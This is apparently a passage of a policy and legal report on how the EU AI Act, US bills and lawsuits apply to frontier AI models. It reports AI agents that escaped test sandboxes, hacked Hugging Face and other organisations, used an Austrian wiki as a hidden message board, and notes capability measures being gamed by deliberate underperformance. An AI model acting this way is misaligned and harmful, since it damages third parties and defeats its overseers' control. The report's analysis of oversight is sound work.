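The British institute's lack of legal powers may also have helped, because a developer can show it a weakness without handing evidence to a body that could fine the developer. But ENISA cannot fine model providers either, and OpenAI promptly gave it GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic's caution about who used Mythos and Washington's interest in the list of users probably mattered more in ENISA's case.

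The comparison is a poor test of whether voluntary agreements work better than legal powers, because Europe's powers began only in August and belong to the Commission, not to the agency that was waiting. The British arrangement is also limited, because Anthropic was free to release Fable 5 despite the institute's progress towards a universal jailbreak. Since August, the AI Office has been able to treat such a finding as grounds for a formal evaluation and then require stronger safeguards.

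Neither arrangement protects a foreign tester from the US government. The June order's wording covered any foreign organisation, including the British institute and ENISA.

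## Whether the AI Act covers models under test, July to December 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Soon afterwards Anthropic disclosed that Claude had reached the internet during tests and attacked three outside organisations, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

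The harm came from the companies' own tests, not from customers' use. Most of the EU AI Act's duties for models begin when a provider places a model on the EU market, and Article 2 excludes testing before then. A developer could therefore cause serious harm in Europe with a model that the Act does not yet cover.

Some of the effects reached Europe. The break-in at Hugging Face affected customers in the EU, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. On 5 September OpenAI also confirmed that its agents had used DseWiki, a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board.

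### Incident reports and talk of a recall

Euractiv reported that OpenAI had notified the EU under the AI Act of the Hugging Face break-in. The European Commission confirmed on 7 September that OpenAI had also filed an incident report about the Austrian wiki. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier would not say when that report had arrived, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026).

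The date matters because Article 55 requires providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and OpenAI's leadership reportedly knew about the wiki weeks before confirming it in public. If the company waited that long to tell the Commission, it may have reported too late. But posting messages on somebody else's wiki is not obviously a serious incident, and a company may report something out of caution without accepting that the law requires it. OpenAI's reports are therefore weak evidence that it thinks the Act covers its tests.

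On 11 September researchers described another attack by OpenAI agents, which had targeted RubyGems, a public library of software packages, in May. When a journalist asked about OpenAI's agents at the Commission's press briefing that day, Regnier answered that it was "high time" for providers to get their advanced models under control, and that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". The Commission had held that power since August. Cornelißen considered a recall unlikely, but noted that the Commission had not previously raised one publicly in connection with particular incidents.

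A recall is an awkward remedy for a failed test because it takes a model away from people who already have it, and nobody outside the company has an unreleased model. To justify recalling a product, the Commission would have to show that the version on sale had the same fault. The Commission declined to say which versions of the companies' models were available in the EU, although much of the legal argument depends on that.

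### Who received formal requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in August, and for several weeks it was unclear whether OpenAI and Anthropic had received one. Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen had said only that some developers were left out because they were in close contact with the Commission. In mid-September Cornelißen wrote that the requests had gone mainly to companies outside those informal talks. The Commission had not said whether OpenAI or Anthropic had received a request, but it was in close contact with both, so a reader could reasonably have concluded that neither had.

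On 9 October, Virkkunen told the German news agency dpa that the Commission had demanded information from both companies, according to dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026) reported that several Chinese companies had also received binding demands.

Her speeches were less specific. On 9 October she also addressed the Act's scientific panel at a special meeting on loss of control over models. According to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, she told the panel that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. The requests covered three topics. The first was security, including whether models ran in environments they could not break out of. On 14 October, at a summit in Dublin, she said the requests dealt with "security, external evaluation and monitoring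 how models are used". She did not name any companies.

Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) did name both companies that morning. They had already given the AI Office documents voluntarily, but the office had found these insufficient and asked for more.

In early December a Commission spokesperson confirmed to Bloomberg that the Commission was assessing replies to its requests "from both OpenAI and Anthropic". The date of the requests remains unclear. Bloomberg put them in October, but Virkkunen's remarks to the panel could also refer to the August round. In November Uuk described a report that the Commission had asked both companies for additional information. That report may refer to a second set of questions or give a fuller account of the first.

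The Commission can fine a company for answering a formal request misleadingly, but not for being vague in a voluntary conversation. A request does not settle whether the Act covers testing. OpenAI and Anthropic both sell models in the EU, so the AI Office may question them about their compliance whether or not the Act covers models under test.

The Commission's questions in November were more pointed than those in August. It asked how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessments and their security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models were becoming harder to monitor. The question about effects in the EU is particularly useful to the Commission because its argument for applying the Act depends on the answer.

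On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies and might open them that month or in January. People familiar with the matter said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The spokesperson would confirm only the requests, and neither company immediately replied to Bloomberg.

### What the Act excludes

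The Act has two exclusions for research, which lawyers sometimes confuse. Article 2(6) exempts models developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". This exemption is of little use to OpenAI or Anthropic because they develop their models to sell them.

Article 2(8) helps companies much more. It excludes any research, testing or development activity on a model before it is placed on the market or put into service, and Recital 25 confirms that this includes work on a future product. The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model also leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A company can therefore argue on two grounds that the Act does not cover an unreleased model under test: the activity is excluded, and the model does not yet meet the definition.

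Barry Scannell, a partner at the Irish law firm William Fry, takes this view. He told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity", and that its drafters never foresaw agents escaping during tests. He also thought it "a bit of a stretch" to say that an agent's escape meant its developer had put it into service. The Act's wording supports him there too. It defines putting a system into service as supplying it for first use in the EU, or using it there oneself, for its intended purpose, and an unplanned break-in is hard to describe as either.

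"We won't enforce in the testing phase," a Commission official told Euronews anonymously. But the official said the Commission believes it can enforce the Act if a model escapes from its test and affects the EU market, which the official said had happened with Hugging Face. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus leaking from a laboratory.

The comparison explains why someone might want the law to work this way, but it doesn't show that it does, because affecting a market is different from placing a product on it. The official's phrase resembles the Act's definition of systemic risk, which refers to a significant impact on the EU market. But that definition determines which dangers a provider must assess, not when the provider's duties begin. Article 2(8) still leaves the victims of an escape some recourse to law, since it requires developers to test in accordance with other EU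 law. National laws on computer crime and compensation can also apply.

The Commission has better arguments elsewhere in the Act. Article 55 requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from a model's "development", as well as from its release or use. Under Recital 115, a provider should report a serious incident caused by "the development or use of the model". Under Recital 114, providers should take measures throughout the model's life. These references to development would seem to have little purpose if the exclusion covered everything that happens in a laboratory.

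A defender of the developers could reasonably reply that the references to development still mean something even if no duty applies before release, because companies keep developing models after they release them. Those references may also require a provider to look back at how it built a model once that model is on sale. The recitals also cannot override Article 2(8).

Under the last sentence of Article 2(8), the exclusion does not cover "testing in real world conditions". An agent that breaks into Hugging Face is acting in the real world, but the Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to collect data about how it performs. Anthropic said in its September account of its incidents that the models had been told they were in a simulation, and that a mistake in the set-up had connected them to the internet.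 An accident of that kind does not fit the definition well. The argument that the Act applies would be stronger if a developer had deliberately given an agent access to live websites and watched what it did.

Effects on people in Europe do not by themselves settle whether the Act covers a model under test either. The Act has a clause on foreign systems whose output people use in the EU, and an agent is a system built around a model. However, the clause does not help the Commission much, because Article 2(8) excludes the testing of systems as well as models, and the duties at issue fall on model providers.

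Few independent scholars had taken a public position on these incidents by early December. Uuk lists the computer scientist Stuart Russell among the researchers who joined November's open letter to EU leaders, which complained of attacks on European IT systems and called for full enforcement of the Act. Because the letter supports enforcement in general, it is weaker evidence about Article 2.

### Three models that escape from a test

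The dispute varies with the model under test. Suppose in each case that the model breaks into the computers of a company in Lyon.

#### A model nobody has released

The developer has trained an entirely new model and supplied it to no one, so on Scannell's reading the Act does not apply to the test. The company in Lyon might be able to sue, and the police might investigate, but the AI Office could not fine the developer for failing to contain the model. If the developer later released the model in the EU, it would have to assess the model's risks, and it could hardly do that properly without considering a break-in it already knew about.

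On the Commission's reading, the damage in Lyon makes the Act apply immediately. But it is difficult to identify which duty the developer has broken. Article 55 applies to the provider of a model with systemic risk, and a company becomes a model's provider by placing that model on the market. Selling an older model in Europe does not obviously make the company answerable under Article 55 for every new model in its laboratory.

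The Commission could point out that it already expects to be notified before release that a model will cross the computing threshold, which shows that the Act is not only about products on sale. But Scannell has the stronger case here, because the notification duty also shows that the legislators could write an early duty when they wanted one, and they did not write one about containing tests.

#### A released model under further test

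If the developer already sells the model in Europe and is running new tests on it, the exclusion in Article 2(8) no longer applies, because it covers only testing before a model reaches the market. The developer must assess risks, protect the model and report serious incidents, whether the break-in began with a customer or in the developer's own laboratory.

The duties apply to the model, and safeguards such as external filters do not make it a different model. The developer's argument would therefore be weak if it claimed to be testing a different product, such as a version without safeguards that it would never sell to the public. This makes the Commission official's promise not to enforce "in the testing phase" more lenient than the Act requires, at least if the official meant it to cover released models.

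In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic named Claude Mythos 5 as a model that had uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository during a test. Mythos 5 is the same trained model as Fable 5, which Anthropic put on sale in Europe on 9 June. If the test took place after that date, Anthropic would find it hard to rely on the exclusion. If it took place earlier, the case resembles that of an unreleased model. Euronews reported that both companies' incidents happened before the models were on the EU market, so one of the Commission's first tasks is to establish when the tests took place and exactly which versions were involved.

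#### A new version of a released model

The hardest case is when a developer has trained a released model further and is testing the new version before releasing it. The Commission's guidelines treat a model and its developer's later versions of it as the same model. On that view, the model is already on the market, and Article 55 covers the test of the new version.

A developer could object that customers have never received the new version and that Article 2(8) exists to protect this kind of work. The guidelines do not bind the courts, and a judge would probably want to know how much the new version differs from the old one, in particular whether it came from the same main training run. A modest update with the same weaknesses is easy to treat as the same model, but this is harder for a version that can break into networks its predecessor could not, even though such a version most needs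 supervision.

If the courts accepted both the guidelines on this point and Scannell's reading on new models, the Act would cover a small update more fully than a new model with unfamiliar abilities. That would be a strange way to regulate danger, but it follows from the Act's focus on products.

The remaining questions are factual. The Commission would need to show what the incident did inside the EU and whether the developer's existing risk assessment had considered that a model might escape. A developer that had assessed this risk and taken sensible precautions might have complied with Article 55 even though the precautions failed. A developer can also breach its duty to assess risks without anyone being harmed.

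### Reporting and release under each reading

The scientific panel warned Virkkunen in October that many incidents might be going unreported, according to Bot Mutiny. It also thought that leading developers were building ever more powerful models with inadequate security, and that more capable models tended to stray further from what their designers intended. If the Act does not cover tests of unreleased models, developers have no duty under Article 55 to report an escape, and the AI Office must rely on hearing of it from companies that choose to report it, journalists or victims. Mätzler notes that the Office has set up a tool for whistleblowers, which may help.

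Developers run these tests partly to find out whether a model is dangerous. Under a wider reading of the Act, a company that fears a fine of 3% of its worldwide turnover may test less ambitiously or describe its results less frankly. The official's distinction between a test and an escape reduces that risk, since a developer that contains its models properly would not have to fear a fine for running difficult tests on them.

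The incidents also affected how Virkkunen spoke about release decisions. She told dpa that fierce competition created a clear danger that companies would sell products they had not tested enough. She suspected that some of the industry's warnings about its own products were marketing, but said a company that calls its system very dangerous should not put it on the market. This is sensible advice, but the Act gives her no general power to enforce it before a release, and a company might reply that it learned of the danger only by running the tests.

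### California's suit against OpenAI

In the United States, California's SB 53 covers internal use as well as release, so in principle it leaves no gap in coverage before release. But its narrow definition of an incident excluded the Hugging Face break-in.

California nevertheless sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). The allegation resembles a negligence claim. It concerns what OpenAI should have expected and what precautions it took, and in principle it does not matter whether the agents ran on a product or a prototype. OpenAI could argue that nobody could have predicted this particular behaviour, but it would have difficulty arguing that it owed nobody any care because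 it had not yet released the model.

A legal non-profit had already sued OpenAI in San Francisco under California's computer-crime law over the same break-in. OpenAI called that suit completely without merit. The statute is aimed at people who *knowingly* get into a computer without permission, so the non-profit may have to persuade a court that a company knows what its agents are doing. The state's allegation avoids this difficulty if the state has to show only that OpenAI should have foreseen the danger.

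The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer-protection law, is investigating too. On 14 October, the day of Virkkunen's speech in Dublin, it sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal demands for documents about safety incidents, according to an Axios report that Bot Mutiny cites.

California has clear authority over OpenAI because the company is based there, and the state does not have to show that anyone placed a model on the market. But a lawsuit comes after the harm, and the state must prove its case before a judge who has no staff of AI testers. If the AI Act applies, the European AI Office could examine the model itself and order changes within months. By early December, California's suit was less than three weeks old and the Commission had not opened a formal investigation, so neither approach had produced a ruling on a developer's duties to outsiders while it tests a model.

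## Proposals for binding control in the United States, September to December 2026

In June 2026 the Commerce Department had to stretch export-control law to take Fable 5 offline. By early December, members of Congress had put forward three detailed proposals that would give the government explicit power to stop a dangerous model: Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy. None had become law. The proposals differ mainly on whether a developer must wait for permission to release a model or may release it unless the government objects.

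### From July's FRONTIER Act to December's bills

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the first version of the FRONTIER Act on 23 July with four colleagues, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). They took its contents from the frontier-model provisions of their much longer draft, the Great American AI Act. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists the bill's main duties: publishing descriptions of models, managing risks under a written framework, hiring independent auditors and reporting incidents.

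The July bill would also have let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development or deployment. In exchange, developers would have received some protection from state regulation. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supported the bill, it would have taken precedence over new state laws on outside audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models. Those are the main subjects of the laws in California, New York and Illinois.

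After a summer of break-ins by AI agents, Congress came under pressure to do more. On 16 September, a coalition of non-profits wrote to the Senate's leaders in a letter published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). The coalition asked that the government, rather than the companies, set binding safety standards, that independent evaluations be mandatory, and that states stay free to go further than Congress.

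*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that negotiators were already drafting a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, but would also override state AI laws. *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes proposals from three senators: an AI "kill switch" from John Kennedy, a ban on superintelligence from Bernie Sanders, and a safety bill from Josh Hawley. None of these measures had a timetable for a vote, though Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for one (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). In the House, eleven AI bills had cleared committee over the summer without reaching the floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

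Whether to override state laws was the main obstacle to agreement in most of these efforts, and the states' side gained ground. None of the three main proposals of December overrides stronger state laws. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) calls this a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable. The FRONTIER Act may have lost its Republican lead sponsor, Obernolte, over this change. He is not formally on the revised version, although Trahan has said they are still talking.

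### What the three bills require

All three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and have someone other than the developer evaluate advanced models.

| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form in early December 2026 | Revision of a July bill | Bill announced on 3 December | Discussion draft |
| Who evaluates models | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
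| Condition for release | No approval and no binding federal safety standards | Government approval | Testing, and compliance with standards the government sets |
| How the government stops a release | It blocks a model as dangerous | It withholds approval | The Commerce Secretary blocks an unacceptably dangerous model |
| Stronger state laws | Remain in force | Remain in force | Remain in force |
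| Sponsors | Trahan (Democrat) | Schiff (Democrat) | Beyer and Jacobs (Democrats), Maloy (Republican) |

#### FRONTIER

The July version of FRONTIER covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as California's. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) shows that operations used for any later substantial modification also counted, and that a company became a frontier developer as soon as it started training such a model. Coverage therefore did not depend on a release, whereas most of the EU AI Act's duties for models do.

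The heaviest duties fell on the companies that had spent the most on AI development over the previous 36 months, including spending by their affiliates. California uses revenue instead, but spending is a better test for a company that trains powerful models before it has many customers. Counting affiliates stops companies from avoiding the rules by splitting their budgets between subsidiaries.

#### MONITOR

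Schiff's office describes MONITOR as oversight of "the most advanced--and most dangerous--AI development", in an announcement carried by Targeted News Service. MONITOR is the only one of the three proposals that Hashim and colleagues call a full licensing regime, and they think it would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. The steps a developer goes through would be roughly the same, but a developer can lawfully decline the current review, whereas under MONITOR it could not release the model without approval.

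#### SAFE

SAFE would have government staff test models before companies use them internally and before they release them. It would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, so a pre-deployment evaluation might have come too late to prevent the harm. The liability rule would give the victim of such a break-in a claim even if the model was never released.

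The draft also covers more than individual releases. It would let CAISI, the department's testing centre, require companies to set and follow limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, or on the inputs used to develop them. CAISI could also require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight", which Hashim and colleagues read as a power to ban fully automated AI research.

#### Blocking, appeals and starting dates

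SAFE contains two powers to stop a model. The ordinary power applies if a release seems unacceptably dangerous. The emergency power applies to models that pose a "serious and immediate danger", according to Jacobs, one of the sponsors, quoted in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). The Secretary has wide discretion over what counts as unacceptably dangerous, at least until the regulator has written the safety standards that would help define it.

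The sponsors of SAFE also promise due process. Developers could probably challenge a decision under any of the bills, because the Administrative Procedure Act generally lets a company ask a federal court to set aside an agency's final decision. Congress exempted most decisions under the Export Control Reform Act from that kind of review, so a developer blocked under an ordinary statute would have a stronger legal position than Anthropic did in June. However, a court case could easily outlast the model's commercial life.

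SAFE's emergency power would take effect almost immediately, but most of its other provisions would take 18 months. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 about eleven weeks apart. At that pace, a company could release seven models before the government's evaluators and standards were in place, and only the emergency power would apply to them.

All three proposals will lapse unless they pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so their sponsors will almost certainly have to start again. Democrats will then control Congress, which helps Trahan and Schiff, but President Trump could veto a bill. His administration has spent a year trying to displace state AI laws and may not welcome a bill that protects them.

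Without waiting for Congress, a White House body called the SI Force has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December, according to Hashim and colleagues.

### One release under four procedures

Suppose each bill is fully in force, and a Californian developer trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations. The model is very good at finding flaws in software. The company wants its staff to start using it on 1 March, 50 chosen firms to get it on 1 May, and the public to get it over the internet on 1 June.

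Executive Order 14409 requires nothing before 1 March. The developer can give the government access from 1 April, 30 days before the chosen firms get the model, and officials then help to select those firms. If the testers are alarmed, they can ask the company to wait, but the order gives them no power to make it wait. The release can go ahead on 1 June unless the government uses another law to stop it.

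Under FRONTIER, an independent verification organisation evaluates the model. The developer does not need approval, so the public gets the model on 1 June unless the government judges it dangerous and blocks it.

Under MONITOR, the developer cannot lawfully release the model on 1 June unless the government has approved it. Giving the model to the 50 firms is a harder case. If that counts as a release, the developer needs the government's approval a month earlier. If it doesn't, a company could run a large restricted programme like Project Glasswing without a licence.

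Of these proposals, SAFE would apply soonest. Government evaluators would test the model before 1 March, when no one outside the company has used it, and the model would have to meet the government's standards. The Secretary could then block the release if the results were bad enough.

The procedures differ most when officials are slow or undecided. Under a licensing system, a developer cannot release a model until officials approve it, so an overworked regulator delays everyone. If the government has to object to stop a release, the developer can go ahead when officials do nothing. Licensing also makes the developer argue for release, whereas an objection has to be justified by officials, who usually know less about the model than the company does.

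If the developer planned to publish the weights on 1 June, an objection on 2 June would be nearly useless. MONITOR's design would prevent such a late objection. Under FRONTIER, the verification organisation would have to finish its work, and the government would have to read it and act, before the release date.

### Users and governments abroad

The July bill, published by the U.S. House of Representatives as *The FRONTIER Act*, provides for federal oversight of frontier AI "in interstate and foreign commerce", and its definition of a developer covers companies that operate in either kind of commerce. Under that wording, a foreign company that does business with Americans could also be a frontier developer, so the law could apply to releases outside the United States.

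People outside the United States would gain little from these proposals. Neither the announcement of SAFE's outline nor Hashim and colleagues' comparison of the three bills describes a right of access for foreign users or a role for allied governments in decisions to block or approve a model. If the Secretary blocked the hypothetical model, banks in Frankfurt and Chicago would both lose access to it. If the Secretary approved it, the Frankfurt bank could still lose access through an export order like the one in June, unless Congress also limited the power to issue such orders.

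The companies have paid more attention to other countries, at least in writing. OpenAI's *A Blueprint for a Federal Framework*, from June, presents coordination with international partners as one of the federal government's strengths and argues that the United States is well placed to shape global governance. It still favors American leadership, in which allies would be consulted but no other country would have a vote.

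### Objections to licensing

Critics of the bills worry about having different rules in 50 states as well as about licensing. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) argued that a federal framework could help consumers and industry, but only if it overrides state laws. Londono was commenting on a framework for catastrophic AI risks from Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee. Cantwell published it in October, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

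Jacobs answers that federal rules should be "a floor – not a ceiling", and Maloy, SAFE's one Republican sponsor, wants Utah to be able to set its own safeguards. The state laws enacted so far are similar enough that complying with them all is a small burden for large developers, but Londono's objection would be much stronger if a state required its own licence. A developer with federal approval might then still be unable to sell in California, so a single state could hold up a release.

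In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, an analysis of OpenAI's blueprint, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) observed that a testing requirement binds only "in proportion to CAISI's capacity". A licensing office with CAISI's funding of $10 million a year would either delay every release or approve models it had barely examined.

FRONTIER and MONITOR would shift much of the work to independent verification organisations. Andrew Freedman runs Fathom, a group that promotes the idea. In a statement reproduced by Capitol Releases, he argued that even perfect rules would fail if they stayed fixed, and that a competitive market of accountable verifiers would keep up better. But verifiers competing for business have a reason to be lenient, at least if the developers choose and pay them. The Institute for Security and Technology pointed out that such a market would have to start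 from scratch, and that with only about five frontier developers, government testing could be faster and more independent. OpenAI's blueprint notes that no private company can match the government's classified intelligence or its expertise in nuclear, biological and chemical defence, which is another reason to prefer government testers, though OpenAI may not have intended it as one.

Licensing would also give the executive branch a way to favour some companies over others. This is a serious objection after the private letters of June, and mentioning "due process" in a press release doesn't answer it. To answer it well, a licensing system would need published criteria, written reasons, a deadline for decisions and a quick appeal.

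The sponsors' main argument is that self-regulation has already failed. "No industry gets to police itself, and AI shouldn't be the exception," Jacobs said, pointing to models that had broken out of their test environments and hacked other companies. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) compared AI with social media, where he thinks Congress let companies regulate themselves and regretted it. Both make a good case for outside checks that companies cannot refuse, but don't show that these checks must take the form of a licence. The sponsors disagree on this point, as FRONTIER does not require one.

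### Laws and limits proposed by developers

OpenAI's June blueprint already accepted mandatory testing. The Institute for Security and Technology thought liability was the blueprint's weak point. The threat of lawsuits over severe harms was supposed to help enforce the other duties, but OpenAI had stated liability as a single principle and left others to turn it into a workable rule.

In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had written and had been circulating to lawmakers. It would let the government block the launch of a model that posed a risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in damage, according to The Brussels Times' *Anthropic to put forward AI safety law* (2026). The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. The casualty and damage thresholds are close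 to those in California's definition of a catastrophic risk. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill* adds that the Commerce Department would in effect become the only agency able to stop a model.

The draft angered many of the people who usually agree with Anthropic. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged it much weaker than the July version of FRONTIER and argued that it might make a dangerous model legally harder to stop than it already was. This is plausible, because in June Commerce Secretary Lutnick stopped two models without having to show that they might kill anyone, and a statute with a high threshold could take that freedom away. But Anthropic had also asked for a definite standard after the June order, and it is hard to write a law that treats companies fairly without limiting the Secretary's discretion to some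 extent. The company soon said it would revise the draft (Stanciuc 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

#### OpenAI's limits on capability

On 30 November OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that the leading developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). The developers would raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards were adequate. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

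Such a limit needs a yardstick, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. The tester shows the model a text one token at a time and records the probability *p* that the model gave to each token that actually came next. For a text of *N* tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *N*), where *n* = *N*.

A model that always gave the right token a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8, and a perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1. Better models score lower, so a limit on capability would be a perplexity that no developer could go below until it had shown that its safeguards were good enough. The measure is attractive because a company can calculate it during training, long before anyone could use the model to attack something.

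Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. For example, a developer could train a model to do slightly worse on the agreed text without making it any less able. Kaplan also expected a limit on perplexity to push developers towards reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. This training can make a model much better at writing exploits without making it better at predicting text.

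Kaplan's objections concern the measure rather than the idea of limits, and they apply as much to a regulator as to a group of companies. If Congress passed SAFE, CAISI would need a way to measure "the rate of growth in capabilities" before it could limit it. It could instead limit inputs such as computing power, which are easier to count, but developers keep getting more out of the same amount of computing.

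In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading developers, including chief executives and chief scientists, signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, according to the office of Rep. George Whitesides. Whitesides, a California Democrat, co-leads the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act. In response to the statement, the bill would have CAISI track how well AI systems can develop their successors, but it would not impose any limits.

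### Agreements between competitors

OpenAI's proposal raises a problem under antitrust law. The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and a promise by rival companies to hold back better products closely resembles such an agreement. Good motives are a weak defence because courts mainly consider an agreement's effect on competition.

Developers had reason to worry even before the proposal, because on 18 September chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. The suit alleged that their leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement, as the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). Similar public remarks are weak evidence of an agreement, and a signed commitment to keep models below a common limit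 would be much stronger evidence.

Anthropic's Dario Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver to let developers talk about safety. Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. Both can be right, because companies can share test methods or warn each other about an attack with little legal risk, while agreeing on how capable their products may be is riskier. In November, most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, opposed a formal exemption and welcomed guidance from regulators instead, according to the Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026).

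The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act, a modest bipartisan bill introduced in Congress in July, would let developers share information about security threats, such as foreign rivals' attempts to distil their models, and coordinate their responses. The Office of Sen. Adam Schiff (2026) stresses that the bill includes protections against anti-competitive behaviour. The bill does not clearly cover an agreement to limit capabilities.

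A limit imposed by the government would largely avoid the antitrust problem, because a company that obeys a law is not conspiring with its rivals. Competitors can also legally lobby together for such a law. The easiest legal route to OpenAI's limits is therefore probably a statute like SAFE, which would let CAISI enforce limits on each company without any agreement between the companies.

### A lawsuit to halt frontier development

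Some non-profits are asking a court to go further than any of the three bills. On 12 November, Public Citizen and others sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, seeking to block further development of the most advanced models, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). Public Citizen had signed the September letter asking the Senate for binding standards.

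The suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices. The broadest of these, the Unfair Competition Law, lets a judge order a company to stop a practice that is unlawful, unfair or fraudulent. The non-profits cite warnings from the companies' own leaders that the technology could threaten humanity. They argue, roughly, that a business acts unfairly towards everyone else if it believes this about its product and keeps building it.

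Those warnings are awkward for the companies, but they may not be enough to win the case. To sue under the Unfair Competition Law, a private plaintiff must have lost money or property because of the practice, and most of the harm the non-profits fear has not happened yet. A judge may also think that Congress should decide whether to halt an industry, particularly while bills on the subject are pending there. The companies could also argue that their leaders' warnings were arguments for regulation, and that punishing such warnings would discourage other executives from speaking about risks.

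The case was about three weeks old in early December. Even a complete victory would bind only the five defendants, leaving Chinese developers and any American company outside the suit free to continue.

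## The case for and against public or allied control of access

The decision about who gets access to a frontier model could rest with its developer; the US executive, on security grounds; a regulator acting under a statute and subject to the courts; each market's regulator, for its own territory; or several allied governments together. A good decision-maker would understand the model, answer to the people it affects, act in time and have little room to abuse the power, but none of these five meets all four criteria.

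A country can also divide control of a model among several parties. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* separates nationalising a developer into custody of the model, authority over its release, control of access and the final say. For example, a company could keep custody of the weights while a regulator decided on the release and allied governments helped to choose the first users.

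### The developer decides

The developer has trained and tested the model and watched its own staff use it, so it usually knows more than any outsider about what the model can do. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, accepts that regulators often lack the information to weigh complicated trade-offs. A developer can also act before any law exists, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview.

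Free-market think tanks come closest to arguing that companies should decide on releases. The American Enterprise Institute wants mandatory disclosure as a starting point, which leaves the release decision with the company, and Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute objects that government review amounts to licensing. When Anthropic sued the Pentagon in March, the Cato Institute and two free-speech groups, the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, joined a brief supporting it, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. That case was about a company's freedom to set terms for a government customer, so supporting Anthropic did not commit them to company control of every release.

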